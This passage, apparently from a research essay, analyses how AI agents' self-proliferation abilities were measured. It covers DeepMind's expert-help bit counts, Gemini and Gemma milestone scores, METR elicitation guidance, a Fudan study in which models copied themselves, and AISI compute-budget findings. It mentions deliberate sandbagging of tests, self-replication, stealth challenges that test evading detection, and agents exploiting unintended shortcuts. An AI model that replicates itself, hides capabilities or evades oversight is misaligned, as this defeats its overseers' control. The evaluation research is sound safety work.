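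For an agent, the alteration is the expert's help. Suppose only one command works at some step, and the agent chooses it 20% of the time. If the agent makes 16 proposals, the command appears at least once in 97.2% of cases, and the expert always picks it when it appears. The correct weight for a guided success is therefore 0.2/0.972, or about 0.21. Multiplying this weight by the guided success rate of 97.2% gives the agent's unaided rate of 20%.

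Expert best-of-N replaces that weight with 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is 1/2 for a command at rank 1 and 1/12 for one at rank 3. Both weights are too low when nearly every proposal would make progress, because the expert then changes almost nothing and the weight should be close to 1. The formula never gives more than 1/2. This error compounds over many easy steps, so twenty trivial steps can look like a one-in-a-million event.

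Removing duplicates makes the formula's estimates worse, because the number of duplicates is evidence of how likely an action is. If 12 of the 16 proposals are the same correct command, the agent probably takes it about three-quarters of the time, but the formula still gives 1/2. The formula can also overestimate the probability. If 15 proposals repeat one useless command and the last is correct, the correct one moves up to rank 2 and gets a weight of 1/6, nearly three times its share of the samples.

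The model's own probabilities, which the scaffold has already calculated for the sorting, are unsuitable as weights because each applies to one exact text. An agent may be nearly certain to list the files in a folder and still have thousands of ways to phrase the reasoning before that command, each very improbable. Weights based on a single text would therefore have the same weakness as the golden solution. A correct method would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to the same useful action, or estimate the total by counting samples.

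### The test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested expert best-of-N on the ten tasks they had used to check the milestone method. They did three guided runs per task, with 16 proposals at every step, and compared the average estimate with the share of 100 unaided runs that reached the right final answer. A failed guided run would have counted as infinitely many bits, so they left such runs out of the average, which should have made the estimates more optimistic.

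The last column of the table shows the Expert Completion Ratio, an alternative the researchers proposed. For this measure, the expert counts the useful proposals at each step instead of recording a rank.

| Task | Measured success rate | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
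| Debugging program | 40% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Food sales | 95% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Double then double | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

All ten estimates from expert best-of-N are too low, most by a factor of more than ten. They also don't put the tasks in roughly the right order. Their rank correlation with the measured rates is about 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The estimate for the easiest task, in which the agent submits the number 1 and keeps doubling it, was half the estimate for the hardest.

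The doubling task has eight milestones, and eight picks at rank 1 give 2⁻⁸, or 0.39%. The reported 0.4% is therefore what one would expect if the agent's top proposal had been right every time. Another three runs would probably have given the same wrong estimate. Højmark and colleagues did find that expert best-of-N has a lower variance than plain repeated runs, but lower variance does not correct a bias this large.

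The test applies the method outside the range DeepMind intended. DeepMind brought in an expert only after ten failures at a milestone, whereas the agent could easily do most of the tasks in this test. Where the agent nearly always fails, the one-bit minimum is smaller relative to the real difficulty, so the estimates might be more accurate. Agent script, the only task with a very low success rate, had the smallest error (0.8% against 3%). But one task is weak evidence, and many easy steps around one hard step would still distort the result.

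### How the score depends on the expert

Højmark and colleagues also object that the results are hard to reproduce because they depend on which expert does the choosing. Much of the difficulty is that experts can disagree about what counts as "progress". For example, the agent's top proposal might be to list the files in a folder it has already inspected. One expert considers this harmless and accepts it, which counts as 1 bit of help. Another keeps reading and chooses a better command at rank 4, which counts as 4.3 bits. If the second expert's choice saves several steps later, the two totals may be similar, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

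The number of bits also depends on the expert's knowledge. Someone who knows the wallet software will recognize that an odd-looking command at rank 2 will work, while someone who doesn't may pass over it and choose a familiar one at rank 9. With the same agent and the same list of proposals, the two choices differ by 3.9 bits, which changes the estimated success rate by a factor of 15.

The method gives a single number with no interval around it. An evaluator could usefully repeat the test with several experts and report how far their scores differ, but this would measure only the variation between runs and experts. On the doubling task, the spread might well have been zero, and the estimate would still have been too low by a factor of more than 200.

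Repeating the test also takes a lot of expert time. If a run takes 30 steps and the expert reads every proposal, there are up to 480 to judge. Højmark and colleagues consider the method far less scalable than milestones for this reason. It does have an advantage on open-ended tasks, because the expert can follow the agent along an unplanned route and nobody has to divide the task up beforehand.

### Counting the good proposals instead

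The Expert Completion Ratio replaces the rank with a direct estimate of how often the agent makes progress. The model again proposes N actions, but duplicates are now kept. The expert counts how many would make progress, then continues with the best one. If three out of ten would, the estimated success rate for that step is about 30%. The method then multiplies the rates across all steps, as the milestone method does, treating each message as a small milestone.

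If the four steps in the wallet example had ten, ten, three and six useful proposals out of ten, the estimate would be about 18%, compared with 1 in 288 from the ranks. The first two steps would barely lower the estimate because all ten of the agent's proposals for each were useful.

This method also gives an upper estimate, using the same Bayesian procedure as for milestones but with a much weaker prior, Beta(1/50, 1/50). This prior adds only a twenty-fifth of an imaginary run to the data. The choice of prior matters because a long task has many steps. With ten useful proposals out of ten at all eight steps of the doubling task, a uniform prior would give 50%, while the weaker prior gives the 98.4% shown in the table.

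The estimates follow the measured rates much better than those from expert best-of-N, with a rank correlation of about 0.77. But eight of the ten are too low, and the estimate for freon volume is off by 67 percentage points. The researchers averaged three runs per task, with ten proposals per step, and counted unfinished runs as zero.

Two assumptions could explain part of the error. One is that a proposal that makes no progress ends the attempt, although agents can recover from mistakes. If an agent has a 30% chance of choosing a useful action each turn, and a useless one only wastes the turn, it has a 66% chance of choosing a useful action within three turns. As agents get better at noticing their own errors, this assumption will make the estimates increasingly understate what they can do.

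The other assumption is that every useful proposal leads to an equally good position. Suppose five of ten proposals make progress at one step, and after the expert picks the best of them, one in ten makes progress at the next. The calculation assumes that the other four would also have led to a one-in-ten chance. They may have been worse, which would make the estimate too high. The first assumption makes it too low, and which error is larger will vary from task to task.

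When successes are very rare, the method often has none to count. If an agent passes a step 1% of the time, ten proposals will include no useful one in about 90% of cases. The researchers wanted to test the method on harder tasks, and at the time they advised against using any of these methods, except complete unaided runs, for critical decisions. Højmark and colleagues recommend looking to methods such as weighted ensemble sampling, which was developed for simulations in physics and chemistry. It runs many copies of a process at once, duplicates the ones that make progress, thins out the rest, and tracks how much weight each copy should have in the final estimate. The weights correct for this selection, which the bit formula doesn't do, but someone would still have to define progress for an agent.

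### Uses for the bit count

A bit count can still be a reasonable way to compare models on a fixed set of tasks if the expert, the scaffold and the number of proposals stay the same. The one-bit minimum then affects all the models and cancels out if they take about the same number of steps. The experiment on ten tasks doesn't settle how well this works, because it compared different tasks and didn't test two models on the same task.

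Bit counts are also harder to compare when models differ in how varied their proposals are. If one model suggests the same command 16 times, only one proposal remains after deduplication. Choosing it counts as 1 bit of help if it is useful, and if it isn't, the expert has nothing to choose. A model with more varied ideas might offer the right command at rank 6, which counts as 5.4 bits. The first model can therefore look better on easy steps and much worse on hard ones, more because of sampling than skill.

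The number of bits needed at each step is probably more informative than the total. Suppose one agent gets through twelve steps at rank 1 and needs rank 14 at one other, while a second agent has nine steps at rank 1 and three at rank 3. Both need about 20 bits of help. The first agent has one serious obstacle, and if a better tool or one line in the prompt removed it, which is possible, the agent could complete the whole task unaided. The second agent needs a little help in several places, so no single fix would be enough. The first agent is therefore the more urgent case for a developer who wants an early warning. Reporting the number of steps and the most bits needed at any one step, alongside the total, would make such cases visible.

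## How Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 scored and whether better setups would have scored higher

Google published the scores of both Gemini models in *Gemma 2*, next to those of Gemma 2 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters that attempted the same ten tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed end to end | Tasks with every milestone passed | Milestones passed | Expert bits needed for all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
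| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 (36%) | 13,026 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 (56%) | 11,046 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 12,462 |

The failed tasks include installing a Bitcoin wallet, which the Gemma Team considered the easiest of the ten. All three models have a zero in the first column, so they can only be compared on the milestones and the bits.

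The table has no rule for when a milestone counts as passed, but the natural reading is that at least one of the ten runs at it has to succeed. The nine tasks with known milestones have at least 41 in total. Email setup and any final stages that need a browser would account for the other four.

### Every milestone passed, but no task completed

Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every milestone of two tasks but completed neither. This can happen because the milestones were tested in separate runs. One success in ten runs is enough to pass a milestone, but completing a task requires passing every milestone in the same run.

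The next table shows this for a task with three milestones, like Bitcoin wallet, if the agent has the same success rate at each.

| Success rate at each milestone | Chance of passing all three at least once in ten runs each | Success rate on the full task | Chance that ten full attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 0.8% | 92% |
| 30% | 92% | 2.7% | 76% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 12.5% | 26% |

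An agent with a 20% chance of passing each milestone will probably pass all three at least once, but will very probably fail ten full attempts in a row. The prepared starting states may also have helped.

A related weakness of the milestone total is that one success in ten runs counts the same as ten in ten, so luck matters a good deal at the harder milestones. An agent with a 5% success rate at a milestone has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs, and one with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance. A second test of the same model could easily produce a total one or two milestones higher or lower.

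Gemini 1.5 Pro's lead of nine milestones over 1.0 Ultra is larger than that, but how convincing it is depends on which milestones each model passed, and the table lists only totals. If 1.5 Pro passed all of Ultra's milestones and nine more, two equally good agents would produce such a one-sided result about once in 256 comparisons. If 1.5 Pro passed fourteen milestones that Ultra failed, and failed five that Ultra passed, two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 16 comparisons.

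Gemini 1.5 Pro was very probably a better agent than Gemma 2. Its three-milestone lead would be weak evidence by itself, but the hacking results in *Gemma 2* make luck a less likely explanation. On 76 challenges in which an agent had to retrieve a secret from a simulated server, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62, Gemma 2 27B solved 34 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved 28. The three models ranked in the same order on milestones.

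### What a 15% fall in bits means

Gemini 1.5 Pro needed 1,980 fewer bits of expert help than 1.0 Ultra, a fall of 15%. Bits are a logarithmic measure, so this does not mean it was 15% more likely to succeed, and the same percentage fall can correspond to very different changes in probability. A fall from 10 bits to 8.5 would make success 2.8 times as likely, while a fall from 100 bits to 85, also 15%, would make it about 33,000 times as likely.

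The conversion gives absurd results when applied to the totals. The chance of completing all ten tasks would rise by a factor of 10⁵⁹⁶ and still be only about 1 in 10³³²⁵. These figures aren't useful for judging Gemini, because the bit formula makes even easy steps look improbable and every word in the golden solutions adds bits.

The totals may not even show a general improvement. Milestones may add few or no bits once an agent can pass them unaided. In that case, Gemini 1.5 Pro's nine additional milestones would account for the entire fall if they had added an average of 220 bits each to Ultra's total, and 1.5 Pro could have needed as much help as Ultra on the other milestones. A golden solution of about 680 tokens adds 220 bits if the model gives each token an 80% chance.

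Gemma 2's score also suggests that some milestones affect the bit total far more than others. Gemma 2 passed six more milestones than Ultra and needed 564 fewer bits, or 94 per additional milestone. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed three more than Gemma 2 and needed 1,416 fewer bits, or 472 per additional milestone. A few milestones with long golden solutions could therefore account for most of the total, and an agent could get much better at the others with little effect on its score. The milestone count is crude but easier to interpret.

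### What went wrong in the runs

The reported failures in the Gemini runs include getting stuck in loops, making up facts and carrying out plans incorrectly. For example, an agent might correctly plan to download a wallet program, but make up the address of the download page and request it repeatedly. Pan and colleagues summarize the explanation from OpenAI and DeepMind more broadly as limited creativity, planning, problem-solving and persistence.

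It matters which description is right, because a developer can often prevent a loop with a few lines of code in the scaffold, but fixing poor planning may require a better model. In March 2024, the same month as DeepMind's paper, METR published guidelines for telling such cases apart. The guidelines cover elicitation, the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools, scaffold and compute to draw out a model's best performance, and classify failures by how easy they are to fix.

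| Kind of failure | Examples | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a simple fix works on practically any task | Refusals, software bugs, repeating one unhelpful action, always imagining the same nonexistent tool | Fix it and rerun, repair that step and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | Faulty reasoning about a hard technical concept, forgetting the goal, failing to use earlier information | Try to fix it on separate development tasks, then let any remaining failures stand |
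| Tradeoff: a fix helps on some tasks and does harm on others | Giving up on an approach too early, or continuing with a hopeless one for too long | Treat it in either of the two ways above |

A loop could belong in any of the three rows. If an agent repeats a command because the scaffold cut off the error message, the failure is a bug. If it repeats the command because its instructions tell it to persist, the failure is a tradeoff, since persistence helps elsewhere. If the model has the full error message and can't use it, the failure is probably real. If reading the run isn't enough to tell these apart, the evaluator has to fix the suspected cause and run the task again.

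Hallucinations are similarly ambiguous. METR counts a hallucination as spurious when the model keeps making the same specific mistake, such as assuming that a human is available to answer questions. Someone with no expertise in the task should be able to spot the mistake, and the errors should mostly go in the same direction. An agent that invents a different technical detail in every run would not meet these criteria.

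METR had not tested whether failures really fall into these groups and described its recommendations as informed guesses. Even so, the groups matter for interpreting Gemini's results, because the score table doesn't show how many failures were spurious. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not pass 20 of the 45 milestones, and a better setup might have raised its score much more if fifteen of those failures were spurious than if only two were.

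### What a failed run rules out

A failed run is evidence about a model with a particular scaffold, prompts, tools and limits. DeepMind's bound of 1 in 2,700 for the "Implement paper" task applies to Gemini 1.0 in the agent DeepMind built. More runs of the same agent would tighten the bound but would not make it apply to a different agent.

Suppose a model succeeds in one out of 10,000 attempts with one scaffold and in 15% of attempts with another. An evaluator who tests only the first scaffold could see a thousand attempts fail and correctly report that success with it is very rare, but couldn't infer from that result what a user could do with the second scaffold.

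The METR guidelines give three reasons to care about the better setup. Thieves or employees who have the weights could fine-tune the model. Once the model is widely available, thousands of users will try different prompts and tools. A developer might also have tweaked the model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping most of its ability, which is harder to hide when testers actively try to improve its performance.

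METR therefore wants evaluators to improve their agent on development tasks before running the real test, and to declare afterwards that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically. The best check on that declaration is to have another team try to improve the agent.

Google now accepts much of this reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out its rules for managing severe risks from its models, warns that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk. It says evaluations should be conservative for this reason. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does.

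DeepMind's expert best-of-N method gives some indication of what a better setup might achieve, because a scaffold could use a second language model instead of the expert to choose among the agent's 16 proposals. If an agent gets through a milestone only when the expert chooses, a good automatic selector might be enough to get it through. If the expert finds nothing useful among the proposals, that suggests better selection won't help, although better tools or fine-tuning still might.

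A better setup can also produce a success on a task where every earlier attempt failed. For the task with three milestones and a 20% success rate at each, a scaffold that doubled each rate would raise the chance of at least one success in ten full attempts from 8% to 48%. Better elicitation was presumably most likely to have changed the result on the one or two tasks where each model had passed every milestone.

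### The challenge from Fudan University

In March 2025, Pan and colleagues argued that developers had underestimated their models because they had not drawn out the models' full abilities. Their evidence was that 11 of 32 systems had copied themselves in at least one of ten trials. The best two each succeeded in seven trials. A system based on a model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three.

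Ten trials give only a rough estimate of each system's success rate. Seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. The 21 systems that never succeeded could each have had a rate of up to 31%, so more than eleven may well be able to copy themselves occasionally.

The models succeeded at the task Pan and colleagues set, which shows that fairly small models could already do much of the technical work. The results are much weaker evidence that DeepMind's elicitation was poor, because the team changed the task and the models as well as the setup.

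The tasks differ substantially. DeepMind's agents had to deal with the open web and not just a local container. According to the Fudan team's own comparison, its task overlaps with DeepMind's tests only in getting access to a machine and installing a model and a scaffold. DeepMind's other tasks, such as setting up an email account, building a product or winning a celebrity's endorsement, have no counterpart, so an agent could do very well on the Fudan task and still fail eight of DeepMind's ten.

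Pan and colleagues argue that better models are not the explanation, because even their strongest ones rank far below Gemini 1.0 on many public leaderboards. This is doubtful, at least for the smaller Gemini 1.0 Pro. *Gemma 2* includes a ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from unnamed models. Gemma 2 27B, one of the models in the Fudan study, scores 1218 there, while a January 2024 version of Google's Bard chatbot running Gemini Pro scores 1208. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not how well a model works as an agent, but the ranking does not support the idea that the Fudan models were much weaker. Most of the Fudan models came out between June 2024 and January 2025, after DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.0.

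Newer models alone can raise success rates substantially. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, success rates rose from near zero to about a third in one model generation.

A fairer test of the elicitation argument would keep the model fixed. Both teams tested Gemma 2 27B, so someone could run it on DeepMind's installation tasks with each team's scaffold. If it did much better with the Fudan scaffold, that would be good evidence that DeepMind's setup had limited its performance. Pan and colleagues do have a strong complaint about transparency, since they say the developers released too few details of their scaffolds for others to reproduce the tests.

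Results also depend on how strictly self-replication is defined. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) required that the ability persist and work in different computing environments. Its tests of open and proprietary models found significant obstacles, including trouble retaining context and making decisions among several agents. A model could plausibly succeed on the Fudan task and do badly on this one, because starting a copy once is easier than keeping copies going.

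### What a larger compute budget adds

In 2026, AISI found further evidence for the elicitation argument by giving agents larger token budgets for each task and keeping the rest of the setup the same. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25%. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks only with budgets of ten million tokens or more, and a few tasks took as many as 50 million.

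AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. An evaluator can then mistake a lack of tokens for a lack of ability. On one simulated network attack, which is about 20 hours of work for a human expert, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

If an agent's score is still rising when the budget runs out, AISI treats the score as a lower bound on what the agent can do. This limits the score's use in a safety test, because the developer wants to know the most the agent could achieve.

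A larger token budget might not have greatly improved Gemini 1.0's results. AISI found that newer models benefit more from additional compute than older ones, and the models in its hacking analysis date from April 2025 or later. An agent stuck in a loop would use the extra tokens repeating the same steps. Older models can also be limited by how much text they can take in at once. Gemma 2's limit is 8,192 tokens, so on a long run its scaffold has to drop or summarize earlier steps, whatever the token budget.

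The gains would also have varied across the ten tasks. More compute seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, and AISI saw no benefit from it on a set of healthcare tasks, where every model levelled off within its usual budget. In the Install model task, an agent can send the installed model a prompt and see whether it responds. In Distillation, it can measure how well the small model imitates the large one. Celebrity endorsement gives an agent much less feedback, because an unanswered message doesn't show what was wrong with it.

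A better setup would probably have raised the milestone totals of both Gemini models, mostly on coding and installation tasks, and might have produced a full success or two. There is little reason to think it would have got either model through most of the ten tasks, since there were 29 of the 45 milestones that 1.0 Ultra never passed.

### How the results stand now

The 2024 scores are no guide to what AI agents can do today. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). AISI estimated that the best models, given 50 million tokens per task, have an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that would take a skilled person about 14 hours.

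Several of DeepMind's tasks look short by comparison. A competent person can install a Bitcoin wallet in minutes, and it would be very surprising if a current agent couldn't install one. Tasks that depend on other people are harder to judge this way because, unlike in a hacking challenge, the agent may need someone to reply to its emails.

A recent run of the ten tasks would settle whether better setups would have scored higher, but nobody seems to have published one. The latest scores appear to be those of Gemma 2 27B, from 2024. Google has since changed the risks it tracks and the tests it uses.

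The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, included autonomy as one of four risk areas, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The April 2026 version has no separate area for autonomy. It covers machine learning research, misalignment and three kinds of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

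The tests also changed. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, lists tests of hacking, autonomy and deceptive alignment for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hacking tests still drew on DeepMind's March 2024 paper, but Google tested autonomy with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks that each take a person several hours.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the same three kinds of misuse, machine learning research and, as an exploratory area, misalignment. Its summary of key results does not include the ten self-proliferation tasks. Google used RE-Bench again, without the two tasks that need internet access, and found that Gemini 3 Pro remained well below the alert threshold. For misalignment, it tested whether the model could avoid detection and use facts about its own situation. The agent solved one of four stealth challenges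 and three of eleven situational awareness challenges.

RE-Bench is a harder test of the skills behind Distillation, Inference efficiency and Implement paper, so the self-improvement part of self-proliferation still has a close counterpart. The other two parts don't, because an agent that never uses the internet can't show whether it could earn money, rent a server or start more agents online. Some of the hacking and situational-awareness challenges may involve related skills, but they don't require the agent to combine them and keep a copy running.

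Google DeepMind's newest safety report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), assesses the three kinds of misuse and also loss of control, a broader category that could include self-proliferation. Its section on AI research concludes that AI is automating some components of the research process but not significantly speeding up the whole, and that humans remain involved.

Google now also looks more thoroughly for rare successes, at least in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind gave each Gemini 3 Pro agent between 10 and 200 attempts at a hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. On two challenges, the agent found an unintended shortcut. Experts read the runs, judged that the model could probably have succeeded without the shortcut, and counted both as solved. An agent with a 1% success rate has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once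 in ten attempts, the number DeepMind used for each milestone in 2024, and an 87% chance in 200 attempts.
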